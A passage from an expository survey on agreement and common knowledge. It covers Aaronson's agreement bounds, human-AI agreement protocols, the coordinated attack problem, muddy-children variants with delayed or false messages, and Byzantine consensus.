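The argument from finitely many states guarantees that the agents will agree, but it might take them as long as telling each other everything they know. Scott Aaronson expected to prove that it sometimes does, but in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) he found a bound that does not depend on how much the agents know. If two agents take turns stating their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, then after at most 1/(δε²) messages their estimates differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They need at most 64 messages to be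 within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, and at most 1,000 to be within 0.1 with probability 0.9.

The proof tracks the average square of the agents' estimates over all states in the prior. As an agent learns more, its estimate tends to move away from the overall average and towards 0 or 1, which raises the average square. While the agents still disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises it by more than δε². It cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

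Shortening the messages also makes little difference. Aaronson imagines a third party who hears the whole conversation but has no private information. Each agent says only whether its own estimate is well above, well below or close to the one this listener would make. With these two-bit messages, the agents still reach agreement after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, though the constant in his proof is much larger. For N agents on a network, the number of messages is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another.

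Agents who state their current estimates can end up sending more messages than necessary. Aaronson describes cases in which this approach takes almost 1/ε² messages, while a different protocol needs only two short ones, to which the agents deliberately add noise. As with the muddy children, a group may need many rounds only because its members follow an inefficient rule about what to say.

Aaronson's bound depends on the strong assumptions that the agents are honest, that they share a prior, and that each knows what the other would know in every possible state. The probability of 1 − δ comes from that prior, so if the prior is badly wrong about the world, the agents may fail to agree much more often. The agents must also do the calculations. Aaronson shows how agents with limited computing power can imitate the conversation in a time that does not depend on how much they know, but that time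 grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls the procedure impractical.

Approximate agreement is also a more modest goal than the muddy children's. Each child wants to know a fact, whereas Aaronson's agents want only similar estimates. He points out that two agents who ignored all their evidence and said "one half" would agree at once. Even perfect Bayesians can agree before sharing what they know. In another example from the online review, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. Whatever they roll, both think the probability that the numbers match is 1/6. This is common knowledge from the start, so they could repeat "one sixth" forever without learning anything. If Alice instead says "I rolled a six", Bob immediately knows whether the numbers match. According to the review, cases where the stated probabilities reveal nothing are rare in a certain sense. If the dice are even slightly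 uneven in the right way, each number gives a different probability of a match, so Alice's stated probability reveals her roll.

*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) shows that when two Bayesians agree, their shared prediction is at least as accurate as the best linear function of everything the two of them can observe, whatever their prior. In the dice example, this guarantees only that they do as well as always predicting 1/6, because whether two rolls match does not depend linearly on the rolls.

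### Agreement between people and AI systems

Real people and machine-learning models are not perfect Bayesians. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption that they are with one that a program can satisfy. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model see different information about each patient and exchange estimates until they agree. Both must be *conversation-calibrated*. This means, for example, that if we take all the days on which the doctor said 30% and the model replied 40% in a given round, the predicted outcome must occur on 40% of them. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model.

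Under this condition, Collina and colleagues recover Aaronson's bound without assuming a prior. On all but a fraction δ of days, the two parties agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, and on those days their final estimate is more accurate than either party's first estimate. They also show how to efficiently convert any predictive model into one that meets the condition. If the two exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, they need at most 1/(εδ) rounds, where ε now measures how much worse each thinks the other's recommendation is than its own. For n parties, the bound on estimates is 2n/(ε²δ) rounds, and only one party has to be calibrated with respect to all the others.

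Collina and colleagues give up any guarantee about a single conversation, unless the parties are Bayesians with a correct common prior. Their guarantee is about the fraction of days over a long series, with both parties learning what happened after each day. They suggest that their framework might help explain debates between language models, but their theorems are about numbers and actions, not arguments in ordinary language.

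Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, keeps the Bayesian agents but drops the common prior, which he thinks is too much to expect of a person and an AI system. He considers N agents who must agree about M tasks, each with up to D possible states. In his protocol, they first exchange messages until some common prior fits what they all believe, then follow Aaronson's method. For two agents and one task, this takes on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages.

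Without a common prior, Nayebi's bound grows with D, the number of possible worlds, unlike Aaronson's. D can be very large, since a task that involves thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible worlds. If the agents also have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, the time they need can grow exponentially with D, N and M.

Nayebi concludes that large state spaces are an intrinsic obstacle to alignment, but the state-space size D appears only in his upper bound. That bound describes what his own protocol needs, and a better protocol might avoid D. His lower bound, which is that any protocol must in some cases use on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, does not contain D, and its factor of N² is doubtful. He shows that each pair of agents needs log(1/ε) bits and then adds up all the pairs, but one message can serve many pairs. In his own example, each agent holds a number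 and they all want to estimate the total. They could each send a rounded number to one agent, who adds them up and sends back the result, so the number of messages would grow in proportion to N, not N². If every agent could hear every message, they would not need a coordinator, since each could send its rounded number once and add up all the numbers itself.

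## What a broadcast must guarantee: delivery, timing and a shared clock

The muddy children all hear the father at the same moment, and each knows that the others hear him too. Agents that exchange messages over a network cannot count on this. A message may get lost or reach one agent days before another, and the sender may never find out. Depending on the channel, these problems can add rounds to the puzzle, leave some agents without an answer, or prevent the whole group from ever acting.

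### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray posed the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two generals camp on separate hilltops above an enemy-held valley. They win if both attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. On this night, the messenger gets through every time. How long do the generals need to coordinate an attack?

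They never manage it. Suppose General A proposes an attack at dawn and the message arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it. B would not attack without the message, so A cannot risk attacking until he hears back. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now A knows that B knows the plan, but B cannot tell whether his acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. As with Ann and Bob's e-mails about dinner, each delivery adds only one level of knowledge.

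Halpern and Moses give a proof by induction on the number of messages that have arrived when the generals attack.

- If no message has arrived, B has heard of no plan, so the two cannot attack together.
- Suppose k deliveries are never enough, and imagine a protocol under which the generals attack after k + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it got lost. Since the protocol guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general would then attack without the last message. So k deliveries were enough after all, which contradicts the assumption.

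The generals fail because a simultaneous action requires common knowledge. If a protocol guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, then a general who attacks knows that both are attacking. So whenever both attack, both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on, as with the father's announcement. A group of k muddy children needs only mutual knowledge of depth k. The generals can reach any finite depth if enough messages arrive, but no finite depth is enough for them to attack together.

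Halpern and Moses prove more generally that when any message may get lost, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become so even if no messages had arrived. Agents who share a clock, for example, gain common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but no message can add to their common knowledge. Letting the generals attack at different times doesn't help. If a protocol guarantees that when one attacks the other will *eventually* attack, neither ever attacks. With suitable odds of delivery, a protocol can at best make it very likely that the other will join in.

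### Messages that surely arrive, but after an uncertain delay

Guaranteed delivery is not enough if the agents are unsure how long delivery takes. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2, on a link that never loses a message. It is common knowledge that each message from R2 reaches D2 either at once or after exactly one second. At noon R2 sends a message that does not mention the time.

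At one second past noon, R2 can be sure that D2 has the message. But D2 cannot tell whether the message took a second or no time. If it took no time, R2 has only just sent it, so D2 must wait a second after receiving it to be sure that R2 is sure. R2 knows the message may have arrived as late as one second past noon, so it must wait until two seconds past noon to know that D2 has finished waiting. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second. After an hour they have 3,600 such levels, but common knowledge requires infinitely many, so they never reach it.

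The delay does not by itself prevent common knowledge. If every message took exactly one second, it would be common knowledge at one second past noon that R2 had sent this one. The same would be true if R2 and D2 shared a clock and R2 wrote the sending time in the message, since both would know that a message dated noon arrives by one second past.

These two remedies work because they let both processors become certain at the same moment, which is the only way common knowledge can begin. Suppose a fact is not common knowledge now but will be a moment later. At that later moment, every agent knows that the fact is common knowledge. An agent's knowledge depends only on what it has observed, including its own clock reading. If an agent had observed nothing new, it would already have known a moment earlier that the fact was common knowledge. Since nobody can know something false, the fact would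 already have been common knowledge, which contradicts the assumption. So every agent must observe something new at the moment common knowledge begins.

A message that arrives at an uncertain time cannot create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that messages with no limit on delivery time have no more effect on common knowledge than messages that may get lost, even if all of them are sure to arrive.

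Strictly speaking, no practical network meets the requirement, because there is always some uncertainty about when each machine starts up and how long each message takes. Even a tiny uncertainty of this kind prevents the agents from ever gaining common knowledge that they did not have at the start. The same is true of people. The children may take in the father's words a fraction of a second apart, so his announcement never quite becomes common knowledge. Halpern and Moses conclude that coordination is still possible, but that most of it must rest on something weaker than common knowledge.

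### How delivery changes the number of rounds

Moses and colleagues worked out what happens when the puzzle's announcement is sent by post. Their story is about queens and unfaithful husbands, but it can be retold with machines. Some agents in a group are faulty, and each agent can tell which of the others are faulty but cannot examine itself. A controller sends them all the message "at least one of you is faulty". An agent that discovers its own fault must shut itself down at midnight that day, and everyone notices every shutdown. All of this is common knowledge, as are the controller's honesty, the agents' obedience and the properties of the channel.

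Let n be the number of faulty agents. When we say a message arrives "within b days", we count the day it is sent as day 1, so if b = 3, a message sent on Monday arrives by Wednesday.

| Channel | When faulty agents shut down | With n = 5 and b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement that all hear at once | All on night n | Night 5 |
| Dated messages that arrive within b days | All on night b + n − 1, if n is at least 2 | Night 7 |
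| Undated messages that arrive within b days | Only those the message reaches first, (n − 1)b days after it reaches them | 12 days after it reaches the first faulty agent |
| Messages with no time limit | Never, if n is at least 2 | Never |

With dated messages, slow delivery delays the shutdown by only two nights. Every agent has the message by day 3, and the date makes this common knowledge. A lone faulty agent would see no other faults and shut down on the day the message arrived, by night 3 at the latest. If nobody has shut down by then, at least two agents are faulty. Three more nights without a shutdown raise that minimum to five, and all five faulty agents shut down on night 7.

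Without dates, each additional faulty agent adds the delay again. Suppose only Alice and Bob are faulty, and Alice gets the message on Monday. Bob may not get it until Wednesday. If Alice is not faulty, he will shut down by Wednesday night, so after three silent nights she knows that she is faulty. If Carol is faulty too, Alice must allow for Bob and Carol starting the same three days of reasoning as late as Wednesday, so she needs six silent nights. In general, an agent that sees k faulty agents needs kb silent nights. With five faulty agents, each sees four, so the first shutdown comes 12 days after the message first reaches one of them. That is between night 13 and night 15, counting from the day of sending.

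Faulty agents that get the message later than the first faulty agent never find out that they are faulty. Suppose Alice sees four faulty agents. If she is not faulty, the first shutdown will come 7 to 11 days after she gets the message, depending on when it reaches the others. If she is faulty, the first shutdown will come 10 to 12 days after she gets it. If the first shutdown comes on day 10 or 11, she cannot tell which case she is in, and nothing that happens later will help her. The first shutdown will come on one of those two days if she is faulty and got the message one or two days after the first faulty agent did.

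The controller can prevent this by ordering every agent that discovers its fault to wait before shutting down. Moses and colleagues prove that a wait of b − 1 days is enough and that no shorter wait always works. With b = 3, the agents must wait two days. Their reasoning also takes longer, because each agent has to allow for the others' waiting. Alice needs 20 silent nights instead of 12, and she shuts down two days after that. But every faulty agent now shuts down, each 22 days after the message reached it. The first to discover its fault waits just long enough for the last one, which started up to two days later, to complete its own 20 silent nights.

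Another variation separates knowing the date from having common knowledge of it. Suppose the messages carry no date, but each agent learns when the controller sent them, without knowing that any other agent has found out. All the faulty agents then shut down on night (n − 1)b + 1, and no agent remains in doubt. With n = 5 and b = 3, that is night 13. If the date is printed on the messages, they shut down on night 7. Every agent knows the date in both cases, so the six-night difference is due entirely to the date being common knowledge.

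### Why nobody acts if there is no time limit

If a message is sure to arrive but may take any amount of time, a lone faulty agent still shuts down on the day it receives the message, but if two or more agents are faulty, none of them ever shuts down. Suppose Alice and Bob are both faulty, and Alice sees that Bob has not shut down. He may be waiting because he sees her fault, or he may not have the message yet. Alice can't rule out the second explanation however long she waits, so she never learns anything from his inaction, and Bob is in the same position.

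Messages do not create common knowledge just because they all happen to arrive together. In Van Ditmarsch's retelling, a father promises each of three children a private envelope with information about the mud, and all three envelopes arrive before he first asks his question. If two children are muddy, neither ever steps forward, however often he asks, because each knows that the other's envelope may not have arrived.

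Suppose that on all four channels, every agent gets the message on the day the controller sends it. The five faulty agents then shut down on night 5 after a public announcement, on night 7 if the messages carry dates, on night 13 if they do not, and never if there is no time limit on delivery. The events are identical until the first shutdown, so the differences come only from what the agents know about the channel.

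Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2025), in *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages*, model such a channel by treating the sending of a message and each agent's receiving of it as separate events. They compare the channel to a podcast, which goes out to everybody but which each listener plays alone. If Alice has heard the first episode and Bob is the only other listener, she considers three histories possible: Bob has not listened yet and so does not know the episode exists, he listened before her, or he listened after her. Ordinary public announcement logic cannot represent these differences.

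### Messages that pass around a ring

Moses and colleagues also consider agents who stand in a ring and receive the message one after another, in an order that is common knowledge. If there is no time limit on delivery, knowing the order allows one faulty agent to shut down, whereas without it none would. The last faulty agent to get the message knows that all the other faulty agents already have it, so it can interpret their silence. If it sees k faulty agents, it shuts down k nights after the message arrives. The other faulty agents never shut down, because each of them sees a faulty agent further along the ring and cannot tell when the message gets there.

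When messages are dated, knowing the ring order can do harm. Suppose messages arrive within two days, the date on this one is Sunday, and Alice comes before Bob in the ring. Both are faulty and get the message on Sunday. Bob knows that Alice must already have it. When she does not shut down on Sunday night, he concludes that he is faulty and shuts down on Monday night. But Bob would also have shut down on Monday night if Alice had no fault and the message had reached him only on Monday. Alice cannot distinguish the two cases, so she never learns that she is faulty.

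If the agents did not know the order, Bob could not have been sure on Sunday that Alice had the message. He would have waited through Monday night as well, and both would have shut down on Tuesday. A Tuesday shutdown would have shown that more than one agent was faulty, since a lone faulty agent would have shut down by Monday. Knowing the order lets Bob reach his conclusion a day sooner, but Alice then learns less from his action.

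### An asynchronous version of the puzzle

In the examples so far, only the announcement arrives late, and everyone notices the shutdowns at once. *Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle* (Trufaș, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) reverses this by making the father's statement common knowledge from the start and having the children exchange their answers one message at a time, without rounds. A child who does not know its state reports that in a message, so the children don't have to interpret silence and can manage without a time limit.

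In Trufaș and colleagues' first model, each message also contains the number of the round the sender thinks it has reached. A child who reports round r and does not know whether it is muddy is telling the others that it knows more than r children are muddy. A receiver who sees mud on the sender can add one to r, because the sender could not count itself. Once a child knows there are more muddy children than it can see, it knows that it is muddy. Trufaș and colleagues show that from any starting position some sequence of messages leads every child to the right answer, and that no child ever reaches a wrong one.

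But the numbers reveal more than the answers in the original puzzle do. With four muddy children out of five, a muddy child can work out its state by exchanging six messages with the clean child, without hearing from the other muddy ones. When it announces this, all the others know their states too, even if they took no part in the exchange.

Trufaș and colleagues also describe a shortcut, in which a child who sees s muddy foreheads goes straight to round s − 1. Two messages are then enough for any number of muddy children from two up. One child reports its round, and a muddy child who receives the report works out its own state and tells the rest. The round number reveals how many muddy foreheads the sender sees, so the model avoids the need for rounds partly by letting the children share information that the father's question was meant to keep them from sharing.

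The paper's second model replaces the number with a list of all the messages the sender has received, which prevents the leak in the five-child example. The model seems to work for three children, but its rule for drawing conclusions from these lists does not yet extend to more. The paper is labelled as work in progress, so it leaves open whether children who reveal only their ignorance can solve the puzzle without rounds.

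### What weaker channels produce instead

A channel that cannot create common knowledge may still create something close to it. Halpern and Moses define several such states by adapting the definition of common knowledge. The situation X that the father's announcement creates satisfies the equation X ≡ E(m ∧ X). Common knowledge of m is the weakest solution, meaning the one that follows from every other solution. Replacing E, "everyone knows", with a looser condition gives a looser kind of common knowledge:

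- *Common knowledge within a time window* uses "everyone knows it at some point in a period of length ε that includes the present".
- *Eventual common knowledge* uses "everyone knows it at some time or other".
- *Timestamped common knowledge* uses "everyone knows it when their own clock shows time T".

Undated messages with a delivery limit produce common knowledge within a time window. If the messages arrive within three days, counting the day of sending, then each agent that gets one knows that all the others get theirs within two days of its own. This is enough for actions that the agents must take within two days of each other, but not for simultaneous ones. During the window, some agents may have the message while others do not. Halpern and Moses compare this to a database with copies at several sites, where one site may have recorded a transaction that another has not.

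Messages that are guaranteed to arrive, but with no time limit, produce only eventual common knowledge. This lets a group guarantee that if one agent acts, all the others will act at some point, but not that they will do so within a day of each other or any other fixed period. Messages that may get lost cannot create even eventual common knowledge, which is why the generals cannot agree even to attack at separate times.

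The generals also show that eventually reaching every depth of mutual knowledge is weaker than eventual common knowledge, which is why the equation matters. Suppose every message arrives and the generals keep acknowledging each other forever. For any k, they will eventually have mutual knowledge of depth k that A wants to attack. Yet they never have eventual common knowledge of it, because there is no situation in which each general can be sure that the other will eventually know they are in it.

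Timestamped common knowledge suits agents whose clocks do not quite agree. Suppose the clocks of two processors, R2 and D2, differ by at most δ, and messages arrive within ε. R2 sends a message marked with the time t on its own clock, and adds that it will arrive by t + ε + δ on both clocks. When each processor's clock shows t + ε + δ, that processor knows that the message has arrived and that the other will know this when its own clock shows the same time. If the clocks agree exactly, this is ordinary common knowledge at that time; if they differ slightly, it is common knowledge within a window as long as the largest difference between them. The clock can also be a count of steps. In a system that works in numbered phases, each machine can act at the end of phase 2, even if the machines finish that phase at different times.

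A missing message can also spread information if the agents have agreed on a schedule. In another example from Halpern and Moses, R2 and D2 have perfectly synchronized clocks and an unreliable link. Each sends "OK" once per time unit, but stops if any of the other's messages fails to arrive on time. If R2's message gets lost, D2 notices and stops sending, and one time unit later R2 notices too. The delivery failure thus becomes common knowledge within a window of one time unit.

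Probability can loosen the definition in a similar way. Moses (1986), in *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describes *likely common knowledge*, in which each agent probably knows the fact and probably knows that the group is in this state. He argues that when people think they have common knowledge, they almost always have only this, because somebody may not have been paying attention. The two kinds of loosening can also be combined. If an undelivered message has a one-in-two chance of arriving at each time step, no time limit is certain to hold, but the chance that a given message is still undelivered after 100 steps is 1 in 2^100. Such a channel can therefore give a group what Moses describes as common knowledge "likely within 100 time steps", but it can never give them common knowledge within any fixed window.

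## Mistaken observation, false announcements and agents that do not act on what they know

Even with a perfect communication channel, a group is vulnerable to members who misread what they see, ignore their instructions, lie or break down. One such failure can lead the others to false conclusions, and just the possibility of one often stops them from reaching any conclusion.

### One misread forehead

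Suppose again that Alice and Bob are muddy, Carol is clean, and the father has told all three that at least one of them is muddy. This time Alice misreads Bob's forehead as clean. She thinks Bob and Carol are both clean, so she concludes that she is the muddy one and says "I know" in round 1.

Bob sees mud on Alice and none on Carol. If he were muddy, Alice should have seen it and said "I don't know", so he concludes that he is clean and says "I know" in round 2. Bob is wrong, although he read both foreheads correctly and made no error in reasoning. Alice made the only mistake but happens to be right about herself.

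Carol sees two muddy foreheads, so she knows that nobody could have worked out in round 1 whether they were muddy. She can tell that something is wrong with Alice's answer, but not whether Alice misread a forehead, reasoned badly or lied. She learns more from Bob's answer, because he could believe Alice only if he saw no mud on Carol. If Carol trusts Bob, she can conclude from his mistake that she is clean.

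The opposite misreading does less harm. If Alice reads Bob correctly but sees mud on Carol that isn't there, she expects to wait until round 3. Bob still works out in round 2 that he is muddy. Alice expected Bob and Carol either to both speak in round 2 or to both stay silent, so when Bob speaks alone, she can tell that somebody has made a mistake, but not that it was her.

Small error rates add up quickly, because every agent reads every other agent's answer in every round. Ten agents who each read nine answers over five rounds make 450 readings. If each reading has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 450 are right is 0.99^450, or about 1%. For a 99% chance of a run without errors, the agents would need an error rate of about one in 45,000. If senders instead garble 1% of their answers, all nine readers receive the same wrong answer, and none has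 a correct copy to compare it with. There are then only fifty chances of an error, and about 61% of runs have none.

### Why accuracy must be common knowledge

Even when all the children see correctly, doubts about each other's eyesight can keep them from working out that they are muddy. Suppose all three read each other's foreheads correctly, but Bob thinks that Alice might not have. In round 1 she says "I don't know". She may have seen the mud on Bob, but as far as he knows, he is clean and she mistakenly thought she saw mud on Carol. He therefore cannot conclude that he is muddy.

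With three muddy children, a doubt about a doubt is enough to break the reasoning, as it was when a child might have missed the announcement. If Alice thinks Bob may distrust Charlie's eyesight, she can't tell what Bob's silence in round 2 means. Each additional muddy child adds another level of possible doubt, and only common knowledge that everyone sees accurately rules out doubt at every level.

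The same goes for reasoning. Moses and colleagues point out that if the agents might not be perfect logicians, each must also reason about how well the others reason. They mention Konolige's 1984 puzzle about "not-so-wise men" as a first step in that direction.

Agents who allow for mistakes can use probabilities. *Probabilistic annotations for protocol models* (2021) sketches a puzzle of "noisy muddy mistrustful children", in which each child estimates how likely it is to be muddy, and a probability represents noise or mistrust among the children. Suppose that Alice misreads 1% of foreheads, and that Bob trusts his own eyes and sees that Carol is clean. Before round 1, Bob thinks he is equally likely to be muddy or clean. If he is clean, Alice says "I know" in round 1 with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. If he is muddy, she says it only if she misreads him and reads Carol correctly,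 which happens about 1% of the time. So if she says "I know", Bob should be 99% sure that he is clean. By a similar calculation, if she says "I don't know", he should be 98% sure that he is muddy.

Neither figure is certainty, so under the father's strict rule Bob would have to keep saying "I don't know" forever. He can answer only if the father lets him speak when he is sure enough, and then he will sometimes be wrong.

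### Agents that know but do not act

In the earlier example, a controller has ordered the machines to shut down on the night they discover their own faults. Suppose Alice is the only faulty one. She knows this as soon as she hears that at least one of them is faulty, but she ignores the order. Bob and Carol notice that she is still running the next morning. If they don't suspect her of disobedience, each concludes that Alice must have seen another faulty agent, namely itself. Both healthy agents therefore shut down on the second night, leaving only the faulty one running.

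Agents who know that others might ignore the order to shut down can no longer draw conclusions from each other's inaction. Moses and colleagues show that once disobedience is possible, nobody shuts down if two or more agents are faulty, even if every agent is obedient. Suppose Alice and Bob are both faulty. After a first night without a shutdown, Alice cannot tell whether Bob kept running because he saw her fault or because he ignored the order. Bob has the same doubt about her, so neither ever shuts down. With three faulty agents, each knows that the other two would have kept running whether or not it was faulty itself, so it learns nothing from watching them. The same argument applies to any larger number.

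A guarantee that at most one agent is disobedient would not help, because Alice would still have to allow that Bob might be that agent. In the original story about unfaithful husbands, after a thousand silent nights, the queen writes her subjects a statement that does help: "There is at least one obedient wife whose husband is unfaithful." For the machines, this becomes "at least one faulty agent is obedient". Suppose all the machines hear it at once.

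- If one agent is faulty, it must be the obedient one, so it shuts down on night 1.
- If two are faulty, an obedient one sees one other faulty agent. If it were healthy itself, that other agent would be the only faulty one, and would therefore be obedient and shut down on night 1. When this doesn't happen, the obedient agent knows that it is faulty and shuts down on night 2.
- In general, suppose that whenever exactly k agents are faulty, at least one shuts down on night k. If k + 1 are faulty, an obedient one sees k others. When night k passes without a shutdown, it knows that it is faulty too, and it shuts down on night k + 1.

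So with n faulty agents, all the obedient ones among them shut down on night n. If only one of forty faulty agents is obedient, it still discovers its fault and shuts down on night 40. The other thirty-nine keep running, but the healthy agents can see which ones ignored the order.

The wording matters because the reasoning starts from what a lone faulty agent would do. The new announcement guarantees that such an agent would also act, not just know about its fault as in the original.

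### Lies in the puzzle

In the puzzle, the father asks the children who know whether they are muddy to step forward. Van Ditmarsch's history of the puzzle gives two examples of children who break the rules. In one, Alice is the only muddy child but stays back in round 1. Bob and Carol then both step forward in round 2 because each wrongly concludes that they are muddy, just as the healthy machines wrongly shut themselves down.

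In the other example, Alice and Bob are muddy, and Alice steps forward in round 1, when she cannot yet know her state. Bob concludes that he is clean and steps forward in round 2. Carol, who sees two muddy foreheads, knows that Alice was wrong to move. Bob and Carol would have observed the same thing if Alice had misread Bob's forehead, so they cannot tell whether she lied or made a mistake. Alice still learns that she is muddy, because Bob stayed back in round 1 and so must have seen mud on her.

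Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, argues that if the rules are common knowledge, a child who knows that it is muddy can lie by not stepping forward, though some philosophers hold that an omission is not a lie. He calls a speaker who announces p truthful if she believes p, lying if she believes that p is false, and bluffing if she is unsure. A truthful announcement can therefore be false, as when Bob steps forward because he believes that he is clean. When Alice steps forward too early, she is bluffing if we take her to mean "I am muddy", but lying if we take her to mean "I know that I am muddy", since she knows that she doesn't know.

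Ordinary public announcement logic cannot represent a lie, because it deletes every world in which the statement is false, including the actual world when the speaker lies. Van Ditmarsch's logic keeps all the worlds and only changes which of them the listeners consider possible. Suppose no child is muddy and the father falsely says that at least one is. The actual world, 000, remains, but Alice now considers only 100 possible, Bob only 010 and Carol only 001. Each child believes it is the only muddy one, so all three say "I know" in round 1. The children can immediately tell from these answers that the father lied, since if Alice had been muddy, Bob and Carol would have seen her mud and said "I don't know".

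Until then, the children have *common belief* that somebody is muddy, which is like common knowledge but with "everyone believes" in place of "everyone knows" at every level. A public lie can thus produce the same unlimited levels as a public truth, but they are levels of belief in something false. This is because a listener who trusts the speaker takes a lie for the truth. The axiom for lies is [F¡]Bel_a G ↔ (¬F → Bel_a [F!]G), where [F¡]G means "G holds after the lie that F" and Bel_a means "Alice believes". After a lie that F, Alice believes G exactly when she already believed that G would hold after a truthful announcement of F.

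If a listener trusts a statement that contradicts what she already believes, she has no candidate worlds left, and in this logic she then believes everything. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023) describes how this can happen without any announcement. In its example, three children who play together every day have come to share the belief that at least two of them always get muddy. If one day only Alice is muddy, she sees two clean foreheads, and no world fits both what she sees and that belief.

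Van Ditmarsch describes two ways to avoid this. A listener can accept the new statement and give up any old beliefs that conflict with it, which requires her to rank worlds by how plausible she finds them. Or she can be sceptical and reject any statement that contradicts what she already believes. Carol does this when Alice steps forward too early, and must then guess whether Alice is mistaken, bluffing or lying.

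Carol's beliefs may change even though she rejects Alice's claim, because she now has to consider whether Bob believed it. Alice, who is lying, doesn't know in advance whether anyone will believe her, because she can't see her own forehead. If it were clean, Bob and Carol would both see at once that she had no grounds for stepping forward.

### When any agent may be faulty

Designers of reliable computer systems often prepare for Byzantine agents, which are worse than a lying child because they may behave arbitrarily, including by sending false messages. In the model used in *Fire!* (2021), a Byzantine agent may even "observe" events that never happened, whereas a lying child still sees and hears correctly.

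An agent cannot rule out from the inside that all its perceptions are products of a fault, like those of the philosophers' brain in a vat. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) therefore concludes that if Byzantine agents may be present, no agent can know that a particular event took place. Nor can an agent know that it is working correctly, although *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) notes that it can sometimes know that it is faulty. The children then cannot have common knowledge of the father's announcement, since none of them can know even that he spoke.

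This literature replaces knowledge with a conditional form of belief. Alice believes F if she knows that *if she is working correctly, then F is true*. Her belief can be false only if she is faulty. When Bob sends her a message reporting F, she can infer only that if Bob is working correctly, then he believes F. This weaker condition is called *hope*.

An agent can move from hope to belief when it receives enough independent reports. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) cites a result by Schlögl and Schmid for groups with at most B Byzantine agents. Alice can believe F once it has reached her through B + 1 chains of messages, no two of which share an agent, because at least one chain then contains no Byzantine agent. If at most one child could be Byzantine and the children were free to talk, Bob could believe that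 he was muddy after two others had each told him so.

### Telling different agents different things

When Alice stepped forward too early, Bob and Carol saw the same thing. Over private links, a Byzantine agent can also equivocate by sending one message to Bob and a conflicting one to Carol. The damage this does depends on the size of the group.

In the Byzantine agreement problem, each of N agents starts with a preference to attack or retreat, and at most B of them are Byzantine (faulty). All the non-faulty agents must make the same decision, and if they all start with the same preference, they must follow it. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that agents with private links and synchronized rounds can guarantee this only if fewer than a third of them are Byzantine (N ≥ 3B + 1), according to Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (2018).

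Three agents are therefore too few to cope with one Byzantine agent. Compare three possible situations:

| Byzantine agent | What the other two prefer | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Alice and Carol prefer to attack | Both attack |
| Alice | Bob and Carol prefer to retreat | Both retreat |
| Carol | Alice prefers to attack, Bob to retreat | Make the same decision |

A Byzantine Carol can act towards Alice as if she were honest and wanted to attack, and towards Bob as if she were honest and wanted to retreat. Alice hears Carol and Bob contradict each other and cannot tell which of them is lying. Bob might be lying, in which case Alice must attack, so she does. Bob cannot rule out that Alice is lying, in which case he must retreat, so he does, and the two honest agents disagree. The same argument works for larger groups if each name stands for up to B agents, which rules out every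 N up to 3B.

A true broadcast channel prevents this, because everything Carol sends reaches Alice and Bob in the same form. All three can publish their preferences in one round and follow the majority, counting a missing vote as "attack". Alice and Bob count the same votes, so they make the same decision. Carol's vote affects the result only if Alice and Bob disagree, and even then she cannot make them act differently from each other. Naqvi, Khan and Vaidya (2018), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus Under Local-Broadcast Model*, note that 2B + 1 agents are enough when everyone can hear everyone. Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, credit Rabin and Ben-Or with showing that no smaller number is enough. The channel guarantees only that everyone receives the same message, so Carol can still lie to the whole group at once.

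Broadcasting also helps if each agent's messages reach only its neighbours. Khan and colleagues consider five agents in a ring, numbered 1 to 5, of which at most one is Byzantine. Agent 1 sends a message to agent 4 in both directions, through agents 2 and 3 on one side and agent 5 on the other. If agent 3 alters the message before passing it on, agent 2 overhears this and reports it to agent 1. Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 3 cheated or agent 2 is lying, but one of them must be Byzantine. Agent 5 is therefore honest, and agent 1 can trust whatever agent 4 sends through it.

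In general, agents who broadcast to their neighbours can reach agreement if and only if each has at least 2B neighbours and removing 3B/2 or fewer agents cannot split the network. With private links, the network must also stay connected after the removal of any 2B agents. The ring does not meet this condition, because removing two agents can split it.

These bounds show when a suitable procedure exists, but they don't guarantee that a given group will follow one. Anand and Pappas (2026) found in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that language-model agents can fail to agree even when N ≥ 3B + 1.

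### Agreeing at the same moment despite crashes

Agents that never lie may still need many rounds if some of them can crash. An agent that crashes follows its instructions until then, but in the round of the crash only some of its messages get out, and afterwards it sends nothing. Suppose that at most f agents crash, that every other message arrives in the round in which it is sent, and that all surviving agents must decide in the same round. Halpern describes a simple procedure:

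1. In round 1, each agent tells every other agent whether it prefers to attack or retreat.
2. In rounds 2 to f + 1, each agent passes on everything it heard in the round before.
3. At the end of round f + 1, an agent attacks if it has heard of anybody who preferred to attack. Otherwise it retreats.

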